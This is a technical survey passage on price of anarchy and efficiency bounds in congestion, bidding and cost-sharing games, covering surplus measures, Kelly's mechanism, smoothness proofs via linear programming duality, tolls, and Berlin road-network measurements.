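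A larger version of the 5/2 game replaces each player with 255 identical players and gives each u the cost 2c(x) and each v the cost c(x). Each player pays 3·16 = 48 if everyone chooses well. If everyone chooses badly, each u has 255 users and each v has 510, so each player pays 2·16 + 2·256 = 544. A player who switched back would bring one u to 256 users, just past the jump, and pay 2·256 + 256 = 768, so the bad outcome is an equilibrium. The ratio is 11.3, and it rises to 171 with 65,535 copies of each player. A finite bound requires a limit on how much the cost can rise when the load grows by a small percentage, which an upper limit on the cost itself does not provide.

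## Players who also choose how much to use

So far, every player has had a fixed demand. But drivers can stay at home when the roads are full, and a computer can send less data over a busy link. With variable demand, player i also chooses its total amount x^i, which is worth U_i(x^i) in money to the player. The utility U_i is nondecreasing and concave, so each further unit is worth no more than the one before. The player maximises this utility minus what it pays for the resources.

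### Surplus instead of cost

Total cost is no longer a sensible measure, because it is lowest when nobody uses anything. The usual replacement is the surplus, which is total utility minus total cost:

S(x) = Σ_i U_i(x^i) − C(x).

The efficiency of an equilibrium is its surplus divided by the highest possible surplus, so 1 is the best value and 0 means the equilibrium creates no net benefit.

If demand is fixed, utility is constant, and the allocation with the lowest cost also has the highest surplus, but the surplus and cost ratios still differ. In Pigou's example, the total cost is 1 at equilibrium and 3/4 at the optimum. If the unit of load is worth 10 to the players, the surplus is 9 at equilibrium and 9.25 at the optimum, for an efficiency of 0.97. The efficiency falls to 0.8 if the load is worth 2, and to 0 if it is worth 1. The cost ratio is 4/3 in all three cases. A bound on one ratio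 therefore gives no bound on the other, and an efficiency of 3/4 is not equivalent to a price of anarchy of 4/3.

### Overuse of a single resource

Suppose m players share one resource with unit cost c(x) = x, and every unit is worth 1 to each of them. Under average-cost pricing, player i pays x^i·c(x), as in the load-sharing game. The player's marginal cost is x + x^i, which equals 1 at equilibrium, so each player takes 1/(m + 1). The total load is m/(m + 1) and the surplus is x − x² = m/(m + 1)². The best load is 1/2, with a surplus of 1/4, so the efficiency is

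4m/(m + 1)².

This ratio is 1 for a single player, 0.89 for two and 0.33 for ten. As the number of players m grows, the load approaches twice the best level, the unit cost approaches the value of a unit, and the surplus approaches 0. *Incentive Mechanisms to Prevent Efficiency Loss of Non-Profit Utilities* (2019) describes the same limit for electricity users, with demand tending to twice the optimum and efficiency tending to 0. If demand is fixed, a single resource cannot be used inefficiently, because only one total load is possible.

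Steeper costs reduce the efficiency loss when players choose how much to use. With c(x) = x^p and ten equal players, a similar calculation gives an efficiency of 0.33 for p = 1, 0.49 for p = 4 and 0.94 for p = 100. When the cost rises steeply, a small excess load is enough to deter further use. With fixed demand, steep costs made the price of anarchy large because players could not respond by using less. For any fixed p, the efficiency still tends to 0 as the number of players grows.

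Players who value the resource differently can do slightly worse. In *Worst-Case Efficiency Analysis of Queueing Disciplines*, Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden first replace each utility with its tangent at the equilibrium, as most proofs in this area do. The equilibrium does not change, because it depends only on the slopes of the utilities there. A tangent to a concave curve lies on or above it, so the best surplus cannot fall. Dropping the tangents' nonnegative constant terms then subtracts the same amount from the equilibrium surplus and the best surplus, which cannot raise the ratio of the first to the second. The worst case is therefore among games in which each unit has a constant value a_i to player i.

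For c(x) = x, a player who uses the resource has a_i = x + x^i at equilibrium, so the surplus is

Σ_i (x + x^i)·x^i − x² = Σ_i (x^i)².

Let the highest value be 1. The planner serves only the player with that value, for a surplus of 1/4. At equilibrium that player's load z satisfies x + z = 1, which means that 2z plus the other players' loads equals 1. Subject to this condition, the sum of squares is smallest when z = 2/(m + 3) and every other player takes 1/(m + 3). The surplus is then 1/(m + 3), so the worst-case efficiency is

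4/(m + 3).

The other players' values in this game are (m + 2)/(m + 3), only slightly below 1. Hervé Moulin had found the same worst case by a different calculation in *The price of anarchy of serial, average and incremental cost sharing* (2008).

In *Serial Cost Sharing*, Moulin and Shenker (1992) propose a different way of dividing the cost, which protects small users from large ones. The player with the lowest demand pays an equal share of what the resource would cost if everyone used that amount. The remaining players divide each further increase in cost in the same way. With two players, the smaller one pays half of what twice its own load would cost, and the larger one pays the rest.

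| Players | Average cost, equal values | Average cost, worst case | Serial sharing, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.889 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.640 | 0.571 | 0.595 |
| 10 | 0.331 | 0.308 | 0.469 |
| 40 | 0.095 | 0.093 | 0.354 |

With serial sharing and constant values, the player with the highest value pays the full marginal cost of the resource, so the total load is optimal and the only inefficiency is in how it is divided among the players. The efficiency still tends to 0, but only like 2/ln m. Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden find that a mixture of the two rules can do slightly better than either, with a worst-case efficiency of 0.481 for ten players.

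They also connect serial sharing to Pigou's example. For two players and any differentiable convex total cost, total utility at equilibrium is at least ½·(1 + 1/α) of the optimum, where α is the anarchy value of the resource's marginal cost function. For c(x) = x, α is 4/3 and the guarantee is 7/8. In the worst case, total utility is 7/16 at equilibrium and 1/2 at the optimum. The cost is 1/4 in both cases, so the ratio of surpluses (utility minus cost) is only 3/4.

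### Bidding for a fixed capacity

In the simplest bidding game, the resource has one unit of capacity and costs nothing to run. Each player names a payment w_i and receives the share x^i = w_i/W, where W is the sum of all payments. Frank Kelly proposed this rule for communication links in 1997. The payments are transfers, so the surplus equals total utility.

If players take the price W as given, each buys capacity until U_i'(x^i) = W, and the result is optimal. But a player who raises its bid also raises the price. Taking this into account, the player's best bid satisfies

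U_i'(x^i)·(1 − x^i) = W.

A player with a large share therefore holds back its bid. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004) prove in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* that the unique equilibrium still achieves at least 3/4 of the maximum total utility. The result assumes at least two players, with utilities that are concave, strictly increasing, continuously differentiable and nonnegative at zero.

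The equilibrium condition is the planner's condition with each utility U_i replaced by a modified utility Û_i, whose slope is U_i'(x^i)·(1 − x^i). The equilibrium therefore maximises the sum of the modified utilities. Each Û_i lies between U_i/2 and U_i, which gives a bound of 1/2. This bound is loose for the same reason as the bound of d + 1 from the function Φ.

For the exact bound, we can again assume that a unit has a constant value a_i to each player. Let the highest value be 1, so that the optimum is 1, and let z be the share of the player with that value. The equilibrium condition gives W = 1 − z. Any other player with a positive share has a_i·(1 − x^i) = 1 − z, so a_i is at least 1 − z. The others hold 1 − z units in total, and therefore

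total utility ≥ z + (1 − z)² = 1 − z·(1 − z) ≥ 3/4.

The worst case has z = 1/2. One player values the capacity at 1 per unit but buys only half of it, and many small players, who value it at about 1/2 per unit, share the rest. With just two players, the worst case is 2√2 − 2, or about 0.83, because the second player also limits its demand.

The expression z + (1 − z)² equals the planner's total cost in Pigou's example when 1 − z units use the rising link. Johari and Tsitsiklis noted the resemblance to the 4/3 bound for routing but left open whether the two games are related. They also pointed out that their bound holds for every concave utility, while the routing bound requires affine costs.

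The bound of 3/4 extends to networks if players bid separately for every link, but this game may have no equilibrium. For example, if everyone needs two links of different capacities, the larger link always has spare capacity, so some player can lower its bid there without sending less. Johari and Tsitsiklis ensured that an equilibrium exists by letting players request capacity for free on links where nobody else pays. Hajek and Yang showed that efficiency can be arbitrarily low if players can make only one bid for a whole path.

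A change to the allocation rule can raise the guarantee. Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, divide the capacity in proportion to b_i^(1/α), where b_i is player i's bid and α is between 0 and 1, and charge everyone the same price per unit. The worst-case efficiency is

(1 + 2√α)/(1 + √α)².

The guarantee is 3/4 at α = 1, which is Kelly's rule, 0.89 at α = 1/4 and 0.99 at α = 0.01. Under Kelly's rule, a player discounts its own value by a factor of 1 − x^i. For general α, the factor is (1 − x^i)/(1 − (1 − α)·x^i), which stays close to 1 for small α unless the player has nearly all the capacity. As α approaches 0, the rule becomes a first-price auction, in which only the highest bidders receive anything. The guarantee does not hold for the auction itself, where the optimum can be m/2 times the total utility at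 equilibrium.

These guarantees apply only if the players reach an equilibrium. *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for logarithmic utilities, repeated bidding under Kelly's rule converges when all players use best replies. It also proves convergence for two gradient-based learning rules when these utilities differ only by a multiplicative factor. In simulations that mixed learning rules, the bids sometimes failed to converge, but the players' average payoffs stayed close to those at equilibrium.

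### Bidding when supply can grow

Most resources can carry more load at a higher cost. Write K(x) = x·c(x) for the total cost of a resource and p(x) = K'(x) for its marginal cost. Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2018), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, a paper first published in 2005 with the subtitle *The Case of Elastic Supply*, let the manager choose the load x at which the bids add up to x·p(x). Each player then receives w_i/p(x). They prove that every equilibrium has an efficiency of at least

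4√2 − 5 ≈ 0.657

if p is continuous, convex and strictly increasing, with p(0) = 0. The utilities have to meet the same conditions as before, with a finite slope at zero. On networks, the bound again requires a separate bid for each link.

The proof first replaces the utilities with straight lines and rescales the loads so that the equilibrium load is 1. For a given p, the worst game again has one player with a high value and many small players. Johari and colleagues then replace p with two straight lines, one up to load 1 and one beyond it with the slope that p has just above load 1. Up to load 1, the new line is on or above p, which lowers both surpluses by the same amount. Beyond load 1, it is on or below p, which can only raise the planner's surplus. Neither change raises the ratio, so only the two slopes remain to be chosen.

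In the worst case, p rises to 0.586 at load 1 and is almost vertical after that. At equilibrium, the high-value player, who values a unit at 1, takes 0.414 units, and small players, who value a unit at about 0.586, take the rest. Total utility is 0.757 and the cost is 0.293, which leaves a surplus of 0.464. The planner gives the whole unit to the high-value player and gets a surplus of 1 − 0.293 = 0.707. Equilibrium utility is slightly more than 3/4 of the planner's, but subtracting the same cost from both lowers the ratio to 0.657.

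For marginal costs proportional to x, the exact worst case is 20/27, or about 0.741. For marginal costs proportional to x^B, the worst case rises towards 3/4 as B grows and the cost curve begins to resemble a fixed capacity.

### Choosing quantities at marginal cost

Bidding on every link requires players to know every link's price. In *A Scalable Network Resource Allocation Mechanism With Bounded Efficiency Loss*, Johari and Tsitsiklis (2006) instead let players choose how much to send on each path and charge them the sum of the links' marginal costs. If the marginal costs are affine, efficiency is at least 2/3 on any network.

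A single resource with p(x) = x reaches this bound in the limit of many small players. The player with the highest value, 1, takes 1/3 of a unit, and the small players, with values of about 2/3, take another 1/3 in total. The cost K(x) is x²/2, so the surplus is 1/3 + 2/9 − 2/9 = 1/3, compared with a maximum of 1/2.

A corner in the marginal cost can eliminate nearly all the surplus. Suppose the marginal cost p is 1/2 up to a load of 1 and then rises with slope 50. One player values a unit at 1 and buys 0.01 units, while another values a unit at 1/2 and buys 0.99. The first player does not buy more because the price would rise too quickly, and the second gains nothing by buying less because the price would not fall. The surplus is 0.005, about 1 percent of the maximum. If the curve were smooth, both players would face the same slope and the large player with the low value would cut back,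 so this would not be an equilibrium.

### A general bound for cost-sharing rules

*The Worst-Case Efficiency of Cost Sharing Methods in Resource Allocation Games* (Harks and Miller, 2011) gives one proof for a wide range of charging rules. On each resource, player i pays a charge ξ_i that is zero if it uses nothing and is nondecreasing, differentiable and convex in its own load. The charges together must cover the resource's cost. Since players can always use nothing and pay nothing, the surplus at equilibrium is never negative.

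Let x be an equilibrium, y an optimal allocation and ξ_i'(x) player i's marginal charge. With constant values per unit, the equilibrium inequality means that no option is worth more to a player than its marginal charges, and that the two are equal on every option the player uses. Summing over players and resources gives

S(y) ≤ Σ_e [Σ_i ξ_i'(x)·y^i − K(y)],

S(x) = Σ_e [Σ_i ξ_i'(x)·x^i − K(x)].

The sums omit the index e from the loads, charges and costs. By the planner's own first-order condition, S(y) also equals Σ_e [y·K'(y) − K(y)]. For λ > 0, define ω as the supremum of

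[Σ_i ξ_i'(x)·(y^i − λ·x^i) + λ·K(x) − K(y)] / [y·K'(y) − K(y)]

over the allowed costs, charging rules and loads. Subtracting λ·S(x) from the bound on S(y) leaves the sum of these numerators, which is at most ω·S(y). Therefore S(y) ≤ λ·S(x) + ω·S(y), and if ω is below 1,

S(x) ≥ (1 − ω)/λ · S(y).

The method is the same as for splittable players with fixed demand, but ω now measures the error against the optimum's surplus instead of the equilibrium's cost. The value of ω depends on the costs, the charging rule and the number of players, but not on the utilities or the network.

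For average-cost pricing with c(x) = x, the marginal charge is x + x^i. If z is the largest player's load, the numerator is at most

(x + z)·y − y² − λ·Σ_i (x^i)² ≤ (x + z)²/4 − λ·Σ_i (x^i)².

Here x + z is 2z plus the other loads, so its square is at most (m + 3)·Σ_i (x^i)² by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With λ = (m + 3)/4, ω is at most 0 and the efficiency is at least 4/(m + 3), the exact value found earlier. Harks and Miller prove this bound for every convex unit cost and any set of resources. If only the total cost K is convex, their bound is 1/m.

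Marginal-cost pricing gives a better guarantee for many players. If the marginal cost is differentiable and convex, the efficiency is at least

4/(3 + √(5 + 4m)),

and examples show that it can be as low as 2/(√m + 1). For 100 players, the guarantee is 0.173, compared with 0.039 for average-cost pricing with convex unit costs. For polynomials with nonnegative coefficients, there is a positive guarantee for any number of players: 0.667 if the unit cost has degree 1, 0.613 for degree 2 and 0.572 for degree 3. If all players have the same utility and options, the guarantee is 3/4 for every degree. A single player already attains this value when p(x) = x, because it buys only half the optimal amount to keep the price down.

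Harks and Miller prove that every equilibrium is optimal if each player pays the cost increase that its presence causes, K(x) − K(x − x^i). The player's marginal charge is then K'(x), the same as the planner's marginal cost. But players no longer pay the same price per unit. With c(x) = x and loads of 1 and 3, the smaller player pays 7 per unit and the larger one 5. The charges add up to 22, while the cost is 16. The extra 6 is a transfer, so it does not reduce the surplus, but it does reduce Moulin's measure, which adds up the players' payoffs after charges.

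Harks and Miller leave open which rule is best among those that charge everyone the same price per unit. For affine marginal costs, Chen and Zhang found that an adjusted form of marginal-cost pricing raises the guarantee only from 0.667 to 0.686.

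## Bounds computed by linear programming and duality

A linear program can automate the search for the game whose equilibrium cost is highest relative to the optimum. Its dual can automate the search for the smoothness parameters λ and μ that prove no game is worse. The players in these programs are indivisible, have fixed demands and count as one unit each unless stated otherwise.

### The search as an optimisation problem

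In a game with n players, we can compare an equilibrium with an optimal outcome after deleting each player's options that appear in neither. The equilibrium remains an equilibrium, the optimal outcome remains optimal, and the ratio of their costs does not change, so we only need to consider games in which each player has at most two options.

For each resource, let x be the number of players who use it at equilibrium, y the number who use it at the optimum, and z the number who use it in both. If just one of the y players switches from their equilibrium strategy to their optimum strategy, they incur a cost of c(x) on this resource if they are among the z players already using it, and c(x + 1) otherwise.

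Suppose each resource has a cost of the form q·x. Let θ(x, y, z) be the sum of the coefficients q over all resources with those three counts. The program is then

minimise Σ θ·y²

subject to Σ θ·x² = 1,

Σ θ·[(x − z)·x − (y − z)·(x + 1)] ≤ 0, and θ ≥ 0.

The sums cover all triples that n players can produce, so z is at most x and at most y, and x + y − z is between 1 and n. The first constraint sets the equilibrium's total cost to 1, so the price of anarchy is the reciprocal of the minimum. The second adds up the conditions that no player gains by switching.

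A sum of this kind can hold even when one player would gain by deviating, because another player's loss can offset that gain. To prevent this, we can replace each resource with a cycle of n copies and rotate the options from one player to the next. All players then have the same costs, so if the sum of their conditions holds, each condition holds. *Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019) uses this construction to prove that such a program gives the exact price of anarchy.

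The dual has only two variables, ν ≥ 0 and ρ. It maximises ρ subject to one condition for each triple:

y² − ρ·x² + ν·[(x − z)·x − (y − z)·(x + 1)] ≥ 0.

With ν = 1/λ and ρ = (1 − μ)/λ, this is the smoothness condition for a single resource, and 1/ρ is the usual bound λ/(1 − μ).

### Two players, then three

Two players can produce nine triples. Four of them give the conditions that matter:

| x | y | z | Condition |
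|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | ν ≤ 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | ρ ≤ ν |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | ρ ≤ 1 − ν |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | ρ ≤ 1/4 + ν/2 |

The second and third conditions together imply that ρ is at most 1/2, and ν = 1/2 attains this value. The price of anarchy for two players is therefore 2, with λ = 2 and μ = 0. The further conditions from constant costs also hold at ν = ρ = 1/2, so the price of anarchy is still 2 when all affine costs are allowed.

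The two tight conditions also describe a worst-case game. Each player i has a private resource r_i, and there are two more resources, s_1 and s_2, all with cost x. Player 1 can use r_1 and s_1 together or s_2 alone, and player 2 can use r_2 and s_2 together or s_1 alone. If both use two resources, each has cost 2. A player who switches alone shares a resource and still has cost 2, so this is an equilibrium. If both switch, each has cost 1.

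Recording z is essential. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019) compares its program with an earlier one by Bilò, which tracks only x and y and gives a bound of 2.5 for two players. Bilò's program allows a resource with two users at equilibrium to gain a third when a player switches, which is impossible with two players.

Three players are enough to reach the bound of 5/2. The triple (2, 1, 0) adds the condition 4ρ ≤ 1 + ν. This condition and ρ ≤ 1 − ν both hold with equality at ν = 3/5 and ρ = 2/5, which gives λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. More players do not raise the bound, since the smoothness proof of 5/2 holds for any number of players.

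### Which equilibria a smoothness proof covers

Nadav and Roughgarden, in *The Limits of Smoothness*, apply duality to a single game instead of a class. Their primal program chooses a probability for each outcome x and maximises the expected total cost, subject to the conditions that define an equilibrium. If players may compare their cost only with their part of a fixed optimum y, the dual looks for the smallest p such that, for some multipliers m_i ≥ 0 and every outcome x,

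p·C(y) + Σ_i m_i·[C_i(x) − C_i(y^i, x^−i)] ≥ C(x).

A smoothness proof uses the same multiplier, 1/(1 − μ), for every player. It therefore relies only on the sum of the players' conditions. Nadav and Roughgarden prove that the best smoothness bound for a game is exactly the worst ratio over all distributions that satisfy

E[C(x)] ≤ E[Σ_i C_i(y^i, x^−i)].

They call these average coarse correlated equilibria. The set includes every coarse correlated equilibrium, and also distributions in which some players would gain by switching, provided the others would lose at least as much in total.

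In their example, a job of size 2 and a job of size 1 each choose one of two machines. Each job's cost is the finishing time of its machine. On the first machine, this equals the load. On the second, ignoring a negligible term, it is 1, 2 or 4 for loads of 1, 2 or 3. The minimum total cost is 2 + 1 = 3, reached by putting the large job on the first machine and the small one on the second.

Suppose a mediator always puts the large job on the second machine, and puts the small job there with probability 2/3 and on the first machine otherwise. The expected total cost is 19/3, which is 19/9 times the minimum. The large job's expected cost is 10/3, but it would be only 7/3 if the job always used the first machine. The small job's expected cost is 3, and it would be 4 if the job always used the second. The large job's gain of 1 cancels the small job's loss of 1, so the distribution satisfies the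 average condition even though the large job would benefit from switching.

A smoothness bound relative to this optimum therefore cannot be below 19/9, or about 2.11. With separate multipliers of 4/3 for the large job and 1/3 for the small one, the bound falls to 16/9, or about 1.78, for all coarse correlated equilibria. The other optimal assignment, with the jobs swapped, lowers the smoothness bound only to about 1.95. Nadav and Roughgarden print 16/9 and 49/30 for the two bounds, which do not match the costs they give, but they are correct that separate multipliers can give a tighter bound. If the second machine takes a very long time H for a load of 3, the smoothness bound grows with H, while separate multipliers keep the bound at or below 2.

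The gap disappears in games where all players have the same options and their costs depend only on how many players choose each option. It also disappears for whole classes of congestion games with equal players, because all players are in the same position in the rotated worst-case games.

### Charges that do not add up to the total cost

The smoothness proof starts by replacing total cost with the sum of the players' costs. With tolls, the two are no longer equal, because drivers respond to travel time plus toll, while the planner counts only travel time, since the toll is a transfer. Let C(x) be the total cost of outcome x, and let J_i(x) be player i's cost, including any toll. If the players' costs sum to more than C(x), the first line of the proof becomes C(x) ≤ Σ_i J_i(x), and the proof discards the difference.

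A toll equal to the cost of each resource doubles every charge and leaves the equilibria unchanged, so the price of anarchy for affine costs is still 5/2. But the switching costs also double, and the best ordinary smoothness bound rises to 22/3, with λ = 22/5 and μ = 2/5. If the planner pays subsidies, the charges can add up to less than the total cost, and the ordinary smoothness argument does not apply.

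Chandan and colleagues call a game (λ, μ)-generalised smooth if, for all outcomes x and y,

Σ_i J_i(y^i, x^−i) − Σ_i J_i(x) + C(x) ≤ λ·C(y) + μ·C(x).

At an equilibrium x, the first sum is at least as large as the second, so the left side is at least C(x), and the bound λ/(1 − μ) follows as before. The condition depends only on differences between charges, so adding a constant to one player's charges leaves the best bound unchanged. Multiplying all charges by the same positive number also leaves it unchanged. If the charges add up to C(x), the condition reduces to ordinary smoothness.

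To compute the bound, write K(x) = x·c(x) for the total cost of a resource with x users and F(x) for the charge to each user. The exact program maximises ρ subject to

K(y) − ρ·K(x) + ν·[(x − z)·F(x) − (y − z)·F(x + 1)] ≥ 0

for every triple and every basic pair (K, F) from which the game's resources are built. For each pair, the program needs a number of conditions that grows only with the square of the number of players. Chandan and colleagues prove that the result is the exact price of anarchy, and that it also holds for coarse correlated equilibria. The solution again describes a worst-case game, built from two cycles of resources.

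The pairs of cost and toll functions have to be analysed together, because combining them can raise the price of anarchy. With three players, the price of anarchy is 5/2 for games whose resources all have cost x and no toll, and 2 for games whose resources all have a constant cost of 1 and a toll of x − 1. For games that contain both kinds of resource, it is 2.6.

### Tolls that help and tolls that hurt

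We can also use the program to choose the tolls. Multiplying all charges by ν does not affect the equilibria, so we can set ν = 1 and treat the charges F(1), F(2), … as variables while keeping the conditions linear.

For two players and resources with cost x, the conditions that matter are F(1) ≤ 1, ρ ≤ 1 + F(1) − F(2) and 4ρ ≤ 1 + F(2). The best choice is F(1) = 1 and F(2) = 7/5, which gives ρ = 3/5 and lowers the price of anarchy from 2 to 5/3. After rescaling, the planner can achieve this with a toll of 3/7 on a lone user and no toll on two users. Charging only a lone user helps because the total charge then rises less steeply with the number of users. At a bad equilibrium, players avoid their good option because sharing it would cost too much. A flatter charge reduces the extra cost of sharing, which makes switching back more attractive.

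The marginal-cost toll does the opposite. It charges each user for the delay the user causes to the others, (x − 1)·(c(x) − c(x − 1)). The analogous toll for negligible players makes the equilibrium optimal. With c(x) = x, the cost plus the toll is 1 for a lone user and 3 for each of two users.

The harm appears in the two-player game above if the private resources r_1 and r_2 cost 2x instead of x. Each player in the bad outcome then has cost 2 + 1 = 3. Without tolls, a player would switch, since sharing the good option costs only 2. The toll raises that cost to 3, so the player stays. This makes the bad outcome an equilibrium, with three times the optimal cost. The optimum is also an equilibrium under the toll, but the players may not reach it.

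*Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) computes the price of anarchy for polynomial costs under several kinds of toll. A local toll depends only on its own resource's cost function, while a global toll may also depend on the network and the other players' options.

| Highest degree | Marginal-cost toll | No toll | Best constant local toll | Best local toll | Known global toll |
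|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.15 | 2.012 | 2 |
| 2 | 13.0 | 9.6 | 5.33 | 5.10 | 5 |
| 3 | 57.4 | 41.5 | 18.4 | 15.6 | 15 |
| 4 | 391 | 268 | 89.4 | 55.5 | 52 |

Marginal-cost tolls are worse than no tolls in every row. On a fixed network, they become optimal as the number of players grows, but here the worst-case network can change with the number of players. Local tolls do almost as well as the known global tolls and require far less information.

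These computed values are easy to check, because the dual solution is a proof that no game in the class has a higher ratio and the primal solution is a game that attains that ratio. But a program with n players covers only games with at most n players, so a result for any number of players needs a further argument, such as the integer inequality behind the 5/2 bound. The program also lets players have any sets of options, so its bound can be too high for narrower classes of games. For affine costs it gives 5/2, although on parallel links equilibria without randomisation cost at most 4/3 of the minimum.

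The value 2.012 is also the price of anarchy without tolls when each player chooses a single resource and all resources have the same affine cost. Paccagnan and colleagues believe a more general rule lies behind this match, but solving the linear program does not reveal one.

### Cost shares chosen by a designer

Engineers who program a fleet of delivery vehicles can choose the cost that each vehicle minimises. They may divide each resource's cost equally among its users, or charge each user the cost it adds, K(x) − K(x − 1). Chandan and colleagues use a linear program to find the shares with the lowest price of anarchy. The shares need not add up to the resource's cost.

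The program for evaluating given shares becomes simpler when K is convex and nondecreasing. Suppose also that the charge F is nondecreasing, never exceeds K(x) − K(x − 1), and satisfies F(1) = K(1) = 1. The program then maximises ρ over ν between 0 and 1, subject to

ρ·K(x) ≤ K(y) + ν·[min{x, n − y}·F(x) − min{y, n − x}·F(x + 1)]

for y ≤ x only. The overlap z no longer appears, because the smallest possible overlap is always the worst. Convexity rules out the cases with y > x: extra users at the optimum raise K(y) by at least as much as they raise the cost of switching. The paper then fixes ν at 1 to obtain a closed formula, but this last step fails. For K(x) = x² and equal shares, it would make the bound infinite instead of 5/2.

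For 20 players and K(x) = x^1.8, the linear program finds shares with a price of anarchy 1.17 times lower than under equal sharing and 1.45 times lower than when each user pays its added cost. For K(x) = x², the factors are 1.24 and 1.49, consistent with the values 2.5, 3 and 2.012 in the toll table. The best shares are again flatter than equal ones. For K(x) = x^1.2, each of two users pays 48.4 percent of the cost, compared with 56.4 percent when each pays its added cost.

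### Bounding the optimum with vectors

The programs so far describe equilibria. Another approach relaxes the planner's problem and uses the equilibrium to build a dual solution. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (2026) describes earlier work of this kind, in which the smoothness inequalities arise as dual constraints. *Price of Anarchy for Congestion and Scheduling Games via Vector Fitting* (Kashaev, 2025) uses a single relaxation for several games whose total cost is quadratic in the players' choices.

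Each of the planner's choices is a variable equal to 0 or 1. The pairwise products of these variables form a matrix, and total cost is linear in its entries. The relaxation allows any positive semidefinite matrix that meets a few linear conditions satisfied by the true products, such as having nonnegative entries. Its minimum is at most the true minimum, and any feasible solution of its dual gives a lower bound on both.

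For players with indivisible loads d_i on servers with cost c(x) = x, the dual has a number u_i for each player, a vector v_ie for each player and server, and one more vector v_0. It maximises

Σ_i u_i − ½·‖v_0‖²

subject to u_i ≤ d_i² − ½·‖v_ie‖² + v_0·v_ie for every server e open to player i. The inner product of the vectors for two different players must be at most 2·d_i·d_k if they belong to the same server, and at most 0 otherwise.

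We can check directly that this gives a lower bound. For any assignment, let V be the sum of the vectors for the players' choices. Since ‖v_0 − V‖² is never negative, v_0·V − ½·‖v_0‖² is at most ½·‖V‖². Summing the first constraint over all players and expanding ‖V‖² leaves the sum of d_i² over all players plus 2·d_i·d_k for each pair of players on the same server, which is the total cost of the assignment.

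At an equilibrium x, player i's cost is at most d_i² + d_i·x_e, its cost bound for switching to server e. The dual constraint has the same form, which suggests how to choose the vectors. Let v_ie have s·d_i in position e and zeros elsewhere, let v_0 have t·x_e in each position e, and let u_i = s·t·C_i(x). If 1 − s²/2 = s·t, the equilibrium condition implies the dual constraint, and the dual value is (s·t − t²/2)·C(x). Choosing s² = 2/√5 maximizes the factor s·t − t²/2 at 2/(3 + √5), so the price of anarchy is at most (3 + √5)/2 ≈ 2.618. The same method proves this exact value for all affine congestion games with unequal loads.

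Most of Kashaev's results concern scheduling, where the total cost is a weighted sum of completion times and each machine has a rule for ordering its jobs. The method recovers three known bounds: 4 when machines put jobs with the lowest ratio of processing time to weight first, 2.618 when they process all jobs in parallel and share capacity in proportion to weight, and 32/15 ≈ 2.133 for a random ordering rule. Kashaev extends all three to jobs that need several resources at once, such as the links of a route.

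These bounds compare the equilibrium with an optimum that uses the best ordering on every machine. For the random rule, Kashaev improves the bound from 2.133 to 2 if each job's processing time on a machine is proportional to its weight. The bound is also 2 for all jobs if the optimum must also use the random rule. The published version, *Selfish, Local and Online Scheduling via Vector Fitting*, extends the results to coarse correlated equilibria. Unlike the linear programs, the method does not find the vectors automatically, and it needs a quadratic total cost, which for load-sharing games means affine unit costs.

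### Equilibria that are stable by a margin

*On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* proves that players in worst-case games are also indifferent about switching under local tolls, and examines how far the bound falls when players strictly prefer to stay. It defines the stability margin S by adding up how much each player's charge would increase if that player alone switched to its part of the optimum, then dividing the sum by the total cost at equilibrium.

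Without tolls, the smoothness proof gives (1 + S)·C(x) ≤ λ·C(y) + μ·C(x), so the ratio is at most

λ/(1 − μ + S).

This earlier bound used the λ and μ that are best for S = 0. The new program adds the margin as a constraint. Its variables describe each player's role separately, so their number grows exponentially with n. But averaging over the players gives a program over the triples (x, y, z) with the same value. Its dual maximises ρ + S·ν under the old conditions. Without tolls, the improvement therefore comes from choosing λ and μ separately for each S.

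| Margin S | Affine costs | Degree at most 2 | Degree at most 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 9.58 | 41.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.17 | 8.27 | 33.7 |
| 0.25 | 1.82 | 6.13 | 26.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 4.18 | 19.2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.56 | 9.2 |

These values are for four or more players. For quadratic costs and S = 0.5, the earlier bound is 5.35, compared with 4.18 here. For affine costs, the same λ and μ remain best up to S = 1, so the bound is still 5/(2 + 3S).

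The paper leaves open whether its bounds are exact, but they are exact for affine costs and S below 1. In the modified 5/2 game, where each u costs (1 + δ)x, the margin is S = δ/(5 + δ) and the ratio is (5 + δ)/(2 + δ), which equals the bound 5/(2 + 3S).

The paper solves the linear program with tolls for eight players, cubic costs and margins from 0 to 1. For the best local toll, the best constant toll and the marginal-cost toll, the bound falls as the margin grows. A planner can use these tolls without knowing the margin.

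Cheng and Jiang study the opposite case for negligible players, who accept a small loss. In the dual program behind their bound on the highest cost of an ε-equilibrium, one multiplier measures how much the proof relies on comparing the ε-equilibrium with an exact equilibrium. For affine costs, the best multiplier is positive when ε is below 1/3 and zero otherwise. The bound therefore equals the one relative to the optimum when ε is at least 1/3.

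## Inefficiency computed and measured in particular networks

Inefficiency in road networks that were not designed to be inefficient is usually far below the worst case. *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion* (Jahn, Möhring and colleagues, 2002) computed the equilibrium and the optimum for seven road networks, four of them in Berlin. The largest ratio of equilibrium to optimal total travel time was 1.15. Correa and colleagues contrast this with the bound of 2.151 for polynomials of degree four, the usual model of road delay.

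### Seven simulated networks

The demand for the Berlin networks came from surveys of where people travel, and the other three networks came from a public library of test problems. The travel time on each road was its travel time when empty, multiplied by 1 plus a term that grows with a power of the load relative to capacity. The simulations treat traffic as a steady flow, so they leave out queues that build up and clear during rush hour.

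| Network | Links | Equilibrium total / optimal total | Trip time relative to empty roads (99th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | 76 | 1.03 | 5.1 |
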